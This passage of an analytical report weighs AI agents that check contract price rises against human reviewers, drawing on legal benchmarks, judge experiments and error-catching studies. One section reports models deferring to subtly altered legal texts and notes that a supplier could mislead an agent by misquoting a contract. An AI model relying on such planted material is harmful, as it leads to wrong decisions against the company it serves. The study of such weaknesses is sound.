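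The right measure for a decision like this is whether the agent reached the correct result. The all-pass standard still makes sense for the steps that could change the result, which here are the cap, the index, the notice period and any amendment.

The manufacturer therefore should not use either of Astra for Law's headline figures as p. The share of tasks not passed, 79.2%, would be far too high for routine invoices, and the share of requirements not met, 5.6%, does not determine the share of wrong decisions. The 29.5% from Legal Research Bench is a closer match because it is the share of answers that missed something important, but it is an average across 13 older models, on questions much harder than one about a price clause.

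Overall accuracy can also be misleading. If 960 of 1,000 price-rise requests are valid, an agent that approves everything is right 96% of the time but catches none of the 40 invalid ones. The manufacturer needs separate figures for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

Nobody seems to have published scores for human lawyers on either benchmark. Attorneys graded the answers for Legal Research Bench but didn't take the test themselves. They agreed on whether an answer passed in about 88% of cases, so if a lawyer took the test, a colleague would probably fail some of the answers. Lawyers took a different Vals AI test in 2025, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI tools were more accurate. The agent's all-pass rate of 20.8% shows that its work is usually incomplete, but without a human score it doesn't show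 that an associate's first draft would be better.

An answer that passes a rubric may still not be good enough. Tyler Alexander of Thomson Reuters argues that an answer that only states a legal standard can score as well as one that applies it to the facts (Alexander, 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*). His company prefers to have attorneys judge the work as a whole. The attorneys thought Thomson Reuters's own AI had beaten the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. Alexander adds that real cases cited for something they don't support are more dangerous than invented ones, because a quick check will show that the real cases exist.

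### Contract clauses and policy violations

Tests on single clauses are closer to the manufacturer's problem. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested how well four models could find 41 types of clause in 510 commercial contracts. The models correctly identified whether a clause was present about 86% to 89% of the time. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses that were present and reported a clause in 11.8% of the cases where there was none.

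Finding a clause was easier than reporting it correctly. An AI judge compared the reported clauses with lawyers' annotations and found errors in 51% to 57% of them. The error rate was 65% to 74% for clauses about amounts or obligations, and about 29% to 35% for dates. The grading was strict, and omitting a single exception counted as an error. All four models are now old and current ones probably do better, but the manufacturer still has reason for caution. An agent may correctly report that the contract contains a price cap but get the size of the cap wrong or leave out an exception.

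One test of invoice checking had a much more encouraging result. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether AI models can build agents for businesses, but they also asked people to build some with help from an AI coding assistant. One task was to check supplier invoices against contracts and company policy and flag anything wrong, which is almost exactly what the bracket agent does. Both agents that people built for this task scored 0.99 out of 1 on 60 new cases.

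Another task was to find violations of company policy in documents meant for customers, and to quote the offending words and the rule they broke. The two agents that people built for this task scored 0.43 and 0.66. Agents that Claude Opus 4.8 built did worse than the human-built ones on both tasks, averaging 0.72 on invoices and 0.35 on policy violations. People built only two agents per task, so the exact scores mean little, but the gap between the two tasks is large. A plausible reason is that an invoice can be wrong in only a few ways, while an agent looking for policy violations has to check every sentence against every rule.

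An agent's set-up can matter as much as its model. Srivastava and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 build three invoice agents. When they counted only the lowest score on each case, the result was 97% in one set-up and 26% in another. A manufacturer therefore has to test the agent it will use, since a good score for the underlying model proves little about how that agent will perform.

### The same question in different words

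Older models often read the same contract clause differently when a question was reworded, although those who would drop human review say that an agent reads a clause the same way every time. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models on 138 disputes over insurance contracts. One, based on a real case, was over whether insurance for "landscaping" covers a contractor who installs a trampoline in the ground. The study worded the question about each dispute in nine ways, for example with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or by asking whether the customer was *not* covered. These small changes often reversed a model's conclusion, and the models agreed at best moderately with what ordinary people thought the words meant.

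More recent tests on small models found less variation. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), rewording the question while keeping the facts and legal authority the same changed the verdict in 14% to 23% of human-rights cases, depending on the model. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label contract passages several times under different conditions. Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, changed 4 of 90 labels when the request was arranged differently, and also 4 when the same request was repeated.

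Consistent answers can still be wrong. Over twelve runs, Jev gave the same label every time for 24 of 30 passages, but three of those labels were wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same wrong label every time for four passages. If the bracket agent misreads a clause this consistently, asking it again won't expose the mistake.

The manufacturer can standardise its own questions, but it can't control what suppliers write to the agent. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on subtly altered legal texts, for example by changing the date on which a law took effect. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but the models tended to rely on it anyway, and larger models did so more. A supplier could exploit this weakness by misquoting the contract in its letter. The obvious precaution is to have the agent read the signed contract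 directly.

None of these four studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much the wording of a question still affects their answers. A company that drops its reviewers to make decisions more consistent should at least test whether its agent gives the same answer when a question is reworded.

### Whether the agent knows when it is wrong

Having an agent refer questions to a human when its confidence is low works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. The results in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) are somewhat encouraging for models that reason before answering. In all sixteen combinations of model and question set, these models declined to answer more often when their first answer had been wrong than when it had been right. The questions were not specifically legal.

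Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages from court opinions that each cited an earlier case, and asked which of several statements described what the earlier court had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models, most of them cheap current ones, still chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 passages, depending on the model.

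Models that return probabilities did somewhat better, and Jev did best, choosing a wrong statement in 30% of the 1,670 altered passages, which had no correct answer. But it also answered "none of these" for 26% of the passages that had one. If a law firm sent every "none of these" to a person, that person would have to review about 40% of all the passages, and wrong answers on about 500 of the altered ones would still go unreviewed. The firm could change the threshold to miss fewer errors, but that would mean more unnecessary reviews. Demir ran the text-writing models with little or no reasoning, so stronger models that reason for longer may be better at noticing that no answer fits.

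A model's stated confidence in its answers can be misleading. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer AI services on 60 cases on Indian contract law, asking each for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 was wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 4 of the 60 cases, Perplexity in 9 and Meta AI in 19. A company that sent only answers with a confidence below 9 to a human reviewer would have missed all 19 of those Meta AI mistakes. All three services did much worse on ten cases that depended mostly on a 2018 change in the law, perhaps because many older judgments apply the previous rule. The prompt told each service to answer like a supreme court judge and give a definite verdict, which may have encouraged overconfidence.

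An agent's reported confidence is least useful for catching errors of omission. If an agent checking a bracket invoice never opened the amendment, nothing it read would lower its confidence, so even a well-calibrated agent could report 99%. The manufacturer would do better to compare the agent's log with the list of documents in the supplier's file, and escalate the invoice if the agent did not open all of them.

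## How AI compares with judges, lawyers and law professors

To judge an agent's error rate, a company needs to know the error rate of the people who would otherwise decide. If the bracket manufacturer's agent gets 4% of price-rise requests wrong and its managers get 8% wrong on their own, the company has good reason to use the agent. The managers' error rate also matters in deciding whether to add a reviewer, because a manager is unlikely to correct a mistake she would have made herself.

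### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. A general appeals against his conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, arguing that the prosecution never proved he specifically directed his support towards the crimes. Each participant read an earlier decision that either accepted or rejected this kind of argument. Some versions of the case portray the general sympathetically, as a man who regrets the violence, and others unsympathetically, as one who mocks the tribunal. This should make no difference to the legal question.

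GPT-4o decided the case 100 times. It upheld the conviction in 49 of the 50 runs in which the earlier decision supported doing so, and in about three quarters of the runs in which the earlier decision supported reversal. Whether the general was sympathetic had no significant effect on its decisions. The judges were more lenient when the general was sympathetic, but the earlier decision did not significantly affect them. When he was sympathetic and the earlier decision supported upholding his conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while only 40% of the judges did. The students' decisions were similar to GPT-4o's.

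This experiment shows what influences a decision but gives no error rate, because the earlier decision was only persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, which is the closest the experiment comes to an error count. GPT-4o never did this, but the judges had only an hour and might have noticed the mismatch with more time or a clerk.

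GPT-4o was also less stable than its consistent reasoning suggests. When Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found the same instability in other leading models of the time. The models sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other when given the identical question about a dispute drawn from a real case.

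### A car accident under a rule and a standard

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case and a better model, GPT-5. A woman is seriously injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the only question is which state's law applies. In an earlier study by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide it.

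Some of the judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, where a precise rule tells the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where a vague standard makes the choice depend on which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident. They varied where the parties lived and which party deserved more sympathy.

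GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it in 32 of 61 cases (52%). The table breaks down the judges' results and also shows those of GPT-4o, which followed the law about 90% of the time in an earlier version of the experiment.

| Court | Accident in | Parties lived in | Expected answer | Judges who gave it | GPT-4o's departures from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska law, no cap | 7 of 8 | 0 |
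| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas law, cap | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska law, no cap | 16 of 25 | 0 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas law, cap | 6 of 23 | 21 |

The judges gave the expected answer in 10 of 13 cases under the rule and 22 of 48 under the standard. Most lawyers would predict this difference, but 13 judges are too few to measure it well.

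### What counts as a judge's error

An "error" in this experiment is any departure from the answer that Klerman and Spamann considered legally correct. Posner and Saran use the same definition so that the results are comparable, but they doubt that it fits the South Dakota cases. Under the standard in those cases, the court weighs several factors, including where the injury happened and where the parties lived. According to the official comment, a shared home state is only "likely" to be decisive. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the hospital treatment were all in Kansas, and may have been using the discretion that the standard gives.

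This matters a great deal for the 52% figure, because 26 of the judges' 29 departures occurred under the standard. If all 26 were legitimate, only three errors remain, all among the 13 judges who had to apply the Wyoming rule. Even there, two of the three openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

But many of the 26 were mistakes rather than exercises of discretion. In 14 of them, the judge reasoned that the parties lived in different states. The law looks at where they lived when the accident happened, and they lived in the same state until the driver moved, before the lawsuit. So at least 14 of the 61 judges, or 23%, made a plain mistake on the way to their answer. The judges' error rate is probably much lower than 48%, but it isn't close to zero.

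Some judges may also have disliked the cap. If the judges had applied the law as expected, 46% would have imposed it, but only 31% did. Posner and Saran suggest that some thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, and that the vague standard allowed them to avoid the cap. Legal realists, who think judges do and sometimes should look beyond the formal rules, regard this as a useful part of judging, so they would see GPT-5's perfect score as partly a defect.

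Posner and Saran also infer from the war-crimes study that GPT-4o was the worse judge, because it decided like a law student and few people would want students to replace judges. This seems too quick. Experienced judges may be better than students at most of the job, such as running a trial or recognising an unjust result, and still be worse at applying a precedent to a set of facts. A company that wants an agent to apply pricing clauses mostly needs that last skill.

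### What this means for contract clauses

For precise rules, the comparison favours the agent. GPT-5 applied Wyoming's rule correctly in all 100 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did just as well. If a manager disagrees with such a model about whether a supplier gave 60 days' notice, she should first check her own count. But the choice of model matters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard but never followed the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties lived. A company that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have missed this failure.

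Posner and Saran can imagine AI settling low-stakes disputes by applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges, but they doubt that this covers much of what courts do. The AI model Claude wrote most of *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of the war-crimes study. After Claude's statement that AI could be valuable in cases that call for strict application of a rule, Posner and Saran added that they were "skeptical that there are many such cases". They may be right about courts, because parties tend to settle disputes with clear answers before a judge sees them. No similar process removes the easy cases from a company's invoices, and most invoices are easy.

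With vague standards, a perfect score only means that the model always agreed with the people who designed the test. When the manufacturer considers ending a contract for "material breach", it also needs to know what a court would do if the supplier sued. A model that applies the law strictly may predict this badly. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how many of 25 judges would uphold the general's conviction, it answered 17 or 18 in all four versions of the case. The real share ranged from 40% to 100%, though the groups of judges were small. Such an agent could advise the manufacturer to end the contract based on a formally correct reading that a human judge would reject. Newer models may predict judges better, but following the law in 200 out of 200 runs is not evidence that they do.

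Other comparisons also suggest that AI does relatively better where the law is mechanical. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had graders mark Thai bar exam essays by eight models and 42 students without knowing which were which. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the students 12.0, both below the pass mark of 15. The models equalled or beat the students on two fairly mechanical questions. The remaining question, which was hardest for the models, required them to separate the rules on how partners run a business among themselves from the rules on what they owe outsiders. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports on a study that compared chatbots with people on what a "reasonable person" would think or do, a test that many contracts use. The chatbots came close to human judgments in some areas but showed what the article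 calls "worrisome trends".

In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said he wants "a human to flip the coin" when a case is evenly balanced, because people can then argue about the choice. His concern is legitimacy, so better AI would not resolve it. The concern applies less to a private company, which can decide in advance how its agent should treat close cases.

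### Drafting contracts

In September 2025 the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai published a comparison of 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers, who averaged ten years' experience. LawNext reports that the tools and the lawyers drafted clauses and agreements for the same 30 tasks, supplied by practising lawyers. A draft counted as reliable if a mix of automated scoring and expert review found it factually accurate and legally adequate. The lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer scored 70%, and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3%.

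On 30 tasks, the best tool beat the best lawyer by a single draft. Comparing that tool with the average lawyer is misleading, because it may have been the luckiest of the 13 tools rather than the best. The 13 tools averaged 57%, the same as the lawyers. If all of them had been equally good, with a 57% chance of success on every task, luck alone would typically have spread their scores from about 42% to 72%. Their scores actually ranged from 44% to 73.3%. The test is good evidence that AI tools drafted about as reliably as experienced lawyers in 2025, but weak evidence that any particular tool was better.

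The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, while the tools took seconds. Even if the tools are only as reliable as the lawyers, they would save the manufacturer a lot of time, but someone needs to check the drafts when more than 40% of them are unreliable. All the tools are now more than a year old, and AI has probably gained on lawyers since then because the models have improved much faster than lawyers have.

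### Answering students' questions

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's answers to contract law questions with those of people who teach the subject. Sixteen American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind students ask after class. They then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written each one. According to beSpacific's *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, the AI answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and from NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure so that the professors could not simply reward the longer answer.

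The professors preferred the AI answer in about 75% of 2,918 comparisons. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that they flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12% of professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning, for example because the answers might mislead or confuse. Leodex's news summary, *Stanford Study*, gives the rates as 3.53% and 12.06%.

These percentages are not error rates, because a legally correct answer can confuse a student and an answer with a small legal mistake can still teach the main point. The professors' 12% is still striking. They were answering questions in their own subject that they and their colleagues had chosen, yet a peer considered about one in eight of their answers harmful.

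The AI did about as well as the best professor in the study, who did much better than the average professor. Who reviews an agent's answers may therefore matter as much as whether anyone does. A company that justifies its review step by pointing to its best lawyer should check whether that lawyer actually does the reviewing.

### From the test to the supplier's file

None of these comparisons tested whether an AI would look for the documents it needs. The judges and GPT-5 got the same complete packet of facts, arguments from both sides and legal sources, and the students' questions needed no file. The bracket agent, however, has to find the second-year amendment before it can apply it. This difference is probably one reason why AI can match professionals in these comparisons but fully complete only about a fifth of Harvey's long assignments.

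The judges' experiments did include opposing arguments, since each side had written a brief. GPT-4o sometimes accepted a weak argument. In 6 of its 21 departures, it mentioned a barely relevant Hawaiian case that one party had cited. None of the 17 judges who reached the same result mentioned it. But the briefs were fixed in advance, whereas a supplier who deals with the manufacturer's agent every month can learn which arguments work and repeat them.

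GPT-5's 200 runs also look like stronger evidence than they are, because they are one model's answers to eight versions of one problem. The manufacturer can learn very little from them about how the model would do on 200 different contracts.

The tests were unfair to the people in some ways. The judges had 50 minutes, no clerks and no colleagues to consult, and nothing depended on the outcome. A contracts manager, by contrast, can phone the purchasing department and ask what the parties agreed. But a manager with ninety approvals to get through in a morning has only two or three minutes for each, so a test that gave judges 50 minutes may overstate how well she would do.

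### Whether people and AI fail on the same cases

A reviewer helps most when she is right on the cases the agent gets wrong. Suppose an agent gets 40 of 1,000 price-rise requests wrong, and a manager working alone would get 80 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only about 3 requests, and the manager would have decided the other 37 correctly. If the same confusing clauses mislead both, her 80 errors may include all 40 of the agent's, and she would catch none.

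In the choice-of-law experiment, GPT-4o and the judges did worst in the same type of case. All 21 of GPT-4o's departures from the expected answer came in the South Dakota cases where that answer was to apply the cap. Only 6 of 23 judges (26%) gave the expected answer in those cases, compared with 26 of 38 (68%) in the others. GPT-4o confused where the parties lived at the time of the accident with where they lived later in 12 of its 21 departures, as did the judges in 9 of their 17. A federal judge deciding these cases afresh would therefore have been least likely to correct GPT-4o in the type of case where it made its errors.

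The drafting test was more encouraging. In high-risk tasks, specialised legal tools warned of the risk in 83% of their drafts and general-purpose tools in 55%, while the lawyers gave no warnings. For example, the tools pointed out that a penalty clause might be unenforceable under New York law. One lawyer wrote 9% in a clause that called for a 10% penalty, a mistake none of the tools made. But when a task required the drafter to combine a template, a term sheet and emails, only the human lawyer copied the full company details from a screenshot. LawNext also reports that the lawyers were better at working out what the client wanted and at not giving the other side more than necessary.

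*LawFlow* (2025), a study of how lawyers and AI set up small businesses, includes a similar case. A model flagged that a clause giving someone the first right to buy a share in the business did not explain how to value the share. The human drafters had missed this, and a legal expert agreed that it could cause disputes. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often the errors differ. They do suggest that AI is better at comparing a text with a long checklist, while people are better at using facts that come in an awkward form or from outside the document. Reasoning through a confusing doctrine may be hard for both.

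Even when the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the agent's, the reviewer has to know which answer to trust when they disagree. In the example of 1,000 requests, the manager and the agent would disagree on about 114, and the agent would be right on about 77 of those. If the manager always imposed her own answer, the number of wrong decisions would double from 40 to 80. She improves on the agent only if she goes back to the contract when they disagree to find out who is right.

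Before the manufacturer decides on a review step, it can measure how far its managers' errors overlap with the agent's. It could have the managers decide 500 old requests without seeing the agent's answers, and then establish the right answer wherever the two differ. It would also have to recheck a sample of the requests on which they agree, to find shared errors. At an error rate of 4%, the agent would get about 20 of the 500 wrong. Review could work if the managers had got 18 of those right, but if they had got only 5 right, the manufacturer would do better to rewrite the clauses that both misread.

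## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Most studies of how often human reviewers catch errors are in medicine or on simple online tasks, and few are in law. The share of errors caught ranges from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, and much of the difference seems to come from how easy the errors are to see. The best legal evidence is a trial on debt cases from Los Angeles, in which reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes but lost most of that gain by overruling correct answers.

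### Four minutes per debt case

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff made because the defendant never responded. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are usually the only people who might notice a mistake in the plaintiff's papers. They review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. Research attorneys have about four minutes per file, or roughly four seconds a page, to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

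*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts. Three law students read each file independently, taking about 14 minutes, and the majority view counted as correct. By that standard, the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases, awarded less in 10% and required corrected papers in 32%. The paper's May version, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, covered 100 cases and put these figures at 4%, 4% and 37%. The worst defects include debts past the four-year time limit and missing proof that the plaintiff owns the debt. If 4% is typical, the court wrongly grants more than a thousand of these judgments a year.

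In a random sample of 92 requests, the auditors found six that the court should have refused, and it refused none of them. Six cases are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. A court that catches 40% of such defects would still miss all six about one time in twenty. The papers came from plaintiffs, not an AI agent, so the audit shows how human review works under a heavy caseload, apart from any effect of reviewers trusting machines.

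### What reviewers added to the AI's answers

Worledge and colleagues then built a tool called the Default Assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the tool finds the relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, and discards any that it cannot locate in the original file. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The reviewer can open the page with the quotation highlighted.

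In the trial, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed cases for up to ten minutes each, some with the tool and some without. Worledge and colleagues report that students with the tool got 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements right, a relative gain of 6.0%, and were 25.9% faster. The May version gave a gain of 5.6% and the same time saving. The table shows how often each group and the tool's own recommendations were right.

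| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
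| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The students therefore added about one percentage point to the AI's accuracy, which may be due to chance. They improved accuracy slightly on six requirements but reduced it on the seventh, which only involves comparing the amounts in two documents. On that requirement, the students with the tool rejected 17 of 18 excessive requests but also about 18 proper ones.

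The net gain was small because students corrected many of the AI's mistakes but also got many decisions wrong that the AI had right. In 1,000 of these decisions, the AI alone would get about 73 wrong. Worledge and colleagues say that students caught most of the AI's mistakes, which means at least 37 of the 73. But students with the tool still got about 63 wrong, so the AI must have been right in at least 26 of those cases. That is a false override rate of about 3% or more, somewhat worse than the 2% assumed for the bracket manufacturer's manager. A few of these errors may have come from the time limit, because the trial recorded any decision unfinished after ten minutes as "satisfied".

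Students with the tool spent about 4.3 minutes per case on the seven requirements. At that speed, they would need about an hour of review to get one more requirement right than the AI would alone. That hour is well spent if the correction stops a court from taking someone's wages for a debt they don't owe, but hard to justify if it only fixes an address.

The AI's error rate was already down to 7.3%. If it had fallen below about 5% or 6% while the students' catch rate and false override rate stayed the same, their review would have done more harm than good. In practice, reviewers might trust a more accurate AI more and overrule it less, but then they would probably also catch fewer of its remaining mistakes.

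Wider research on people working with AI has had similar findings. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining the two worked less well for decisions than for creative tasks. Most of these experiments are not about law, and they predate current models. The Los Angeles trial is a mild exception, since the AI was better than the students, but students working with it did no worse than the AI alone.

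The students were new to this work and used the tool for one four-hour session. Court staff have months of practice, which could make them better at spotting the tool's mistakes, but using a mostly reliable tool for that long could also make them careless. Worledge and colleagues planned a year-long study at the court to find out.

### Evidence from outside law

The best-known experiment on missed AI errors, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, tested doctors who answer patients' messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One draft misspelt the name of a drug, another gave outdated vaccine advice, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Each of these errors was missed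 by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. A company or regulator that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful.

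Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on a simpler task. They asked 2,784 online workers in the US to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. The workers noticed 82% of mistyped numbers and 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category. They noticed only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules in the instructions. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a particular accounting distinction, and 79% of the workers rejected it.

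In the bracket manufacturer's case, a reviewer can easily catch an agent writing 30 days where the contract says 60. It is harder to catch the agent applying the right percentage to a price that includes delivery charges, when a definition on another page excludes them.

Some reviewers catch far more errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. People probably noticed so many because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors deleted the false description, and the least experienced one left it in.

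| Reviewers | Field | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles court staff | Law, without AI | Debt claims that the court should have refused | 0 of 6 |
| Law students with the Default Assistant | Law | The AI's wrong recommendations | More than half |
| Primary care doctors | Medicine (analogy) | Serious errors in draft messages | About a third |
| Emergency doctors | Medicine (analogy) | One invented treatment | 5 of 6 doctors |
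| Reviewers of speech-recognition notes | Medicine (analogy) | Clinically significant errors | Nearly nine tenths |
| Online workers | Data checking (analogy) | Mistyped numbers | 82% |
| Online workers | Data checking (analogy) | Figures that broke a rule | 31% |

Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also said that misleading summaries are harder to detect than wrong citations. One had found that AI research tools often cite real cases for claims that do not appear in them, for example about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. Reviewers sometimes miss even invented cases. Naito mentions a filing that cited non-existent cases, which neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later vacated.

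### What makes reviewers miss more

Reviewers probably catch less when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suspected that the doctors' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine, even though more than a fifth had serious errors. A manager whose agent is wrong once in 100 decisions has much less reason to stay alert. Beck and colleagues tested for a similar effect by making the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and found no difference in how people judged the rest. But checking three figures takes a few minutes, whereas a contracts manager may see only correct answers for weeks. None of these experiments measured how often reviewers catch errors from an agent as accurate as companies would want before letting it pay invoices.

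Extra work also discourages corrections. Half of the online workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly better (68% compared with 66%). Many companies ask staff to justify each override but not each approval, which should have the same effect.

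Workers with a favourable view of AI also let more errors through. Sceptical workers rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. This is a problem for companies because the people who volunteer to supervise a new agent are often those who like it most.

Beck and colleagues offered some workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they ranked in the top 10% for accuracy. The bonus did not improve their accuracy, either because it was too small or because they weren't able to catch the hard errors. A manager's career gives her a much stronger incentive, but it can't help her notice a mistake she doesn't understand.

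Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the three of the nine that also did so found much weaker bias than the other six. The survey suggests that participants with no stake in the result have no reason to check it. Biro's experiment is a reason not to rely on professional expertise, because its participants were practising doctors doing a familiar task and they still missed two thirds of the errors, although they knew that no real patient would read the replies.

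### Errors of omission and doing the work again

Williams's argument that nobody can find an omission by reading the output is most convincing for legal research. Williams cites a New York judge who sees "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings, where a brief ignores, for example, binding decisions of the state's own appeal court. Checking the brief's citations won't reveal the missing decisions, so the reviewer has to research the question herself.

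Omissions also seem to be common. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of AI-written medical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. Naito gives rates of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for invented content in clinical summaries. Naito also points out that a summary can contain only true statements and still reverse the meaning of its source.

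Reviewers can catch omissions by reading the output. Fox and colleagues note that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, catching a quarter to a third of each. Five of the 20 doctors noticed that the reply about the sick child failed to consider diabetes. The experiment included only four errors, so it can't show that the two rates are equal. A doctor knows from experience what a reply about those symptoms should contain, and compares the draft with that.

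A written checklist can also help less experienced reviewers catch errors. In the Los Angeles trial, the website listed each requirement, which the court's standard procedure does not. Even without AI, the students rejected 8 of 11 files with defects serious enough to block judgment, while the court rejected none of six. The students also had more time, so the difference can't all be attributed to the checklist. However, they also rejected 18% of the files that had no such defect.

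Links to sources help less with omissions, because a link can only lead to something the tool found. For the students, omissions were hardest to catch in the chain of ownership, where they had to notice missing evidence of who had bought the debt from whom. They caught three of the six defects without the tool and three of six with it. Similarly, a link to the bracket contract's original pricing clause would not lead the manager to the later amendment.

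A checklist and links are enough when someone can list in advance what the reviewer should look at. Williams draws a related distinction between AI-written documents and the software lawyers use to sort documents for a lawsuit. That software works on a fixed set of documents, so lawyers can measure what share of the relevant ones it found. A supplier's file is also a fixed set, so comparing the agent's log with the list of documents can reveal an unopened amendment without anyone repeating the whole job. Legal research has no such list, because nobody can say in advance which of a state's decisions might matter. Williams's conclusion therefore holds for many briefs and memos, but not for most decisions about routine contracts, as long as the amendment is in the file.

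Even a reviewer who repeats the work may miss the AI's errors. In the study of emergency departments, the AI drafts left out six items. When six doctors each wrote notes for the same patients by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the AI. The study interprets this as a sign that the items were not very important. It could also mean that people and AI overlook some of the same things, in which case a person who repeated the work would often miss them too.

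### Whether future reviewers will know enough

Experience helps reviewers notice omissions, but agents are taking over the work that used to give junior lawyers that experience. Nicholas Bednar and three other law professors at the University of Minnesota tested part of this worry with about 100 second- and third-year students. They had expected AI to harm the students' understanding.

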